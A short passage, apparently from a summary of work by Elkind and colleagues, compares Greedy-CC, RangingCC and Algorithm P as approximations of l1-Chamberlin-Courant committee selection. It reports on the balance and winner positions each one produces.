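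Greedy-CC produced fairly balanced committees, but it always starts near the centre, so the combined pictures show a spike of winners in the middle and a gap around it.

RangingCC came closest to ℓ1-CC in both balance and the positions of its winners, and Elkind and colleagues consider it the best of the three approximations. They say they are baffled that it does so much better than Algorithm P, from which it takes all its committees. One likely reason is that Algorithm P only checks whether a representative is above the threshold, while RangingCC compares the finished committees by their ℓ1-CC scores.
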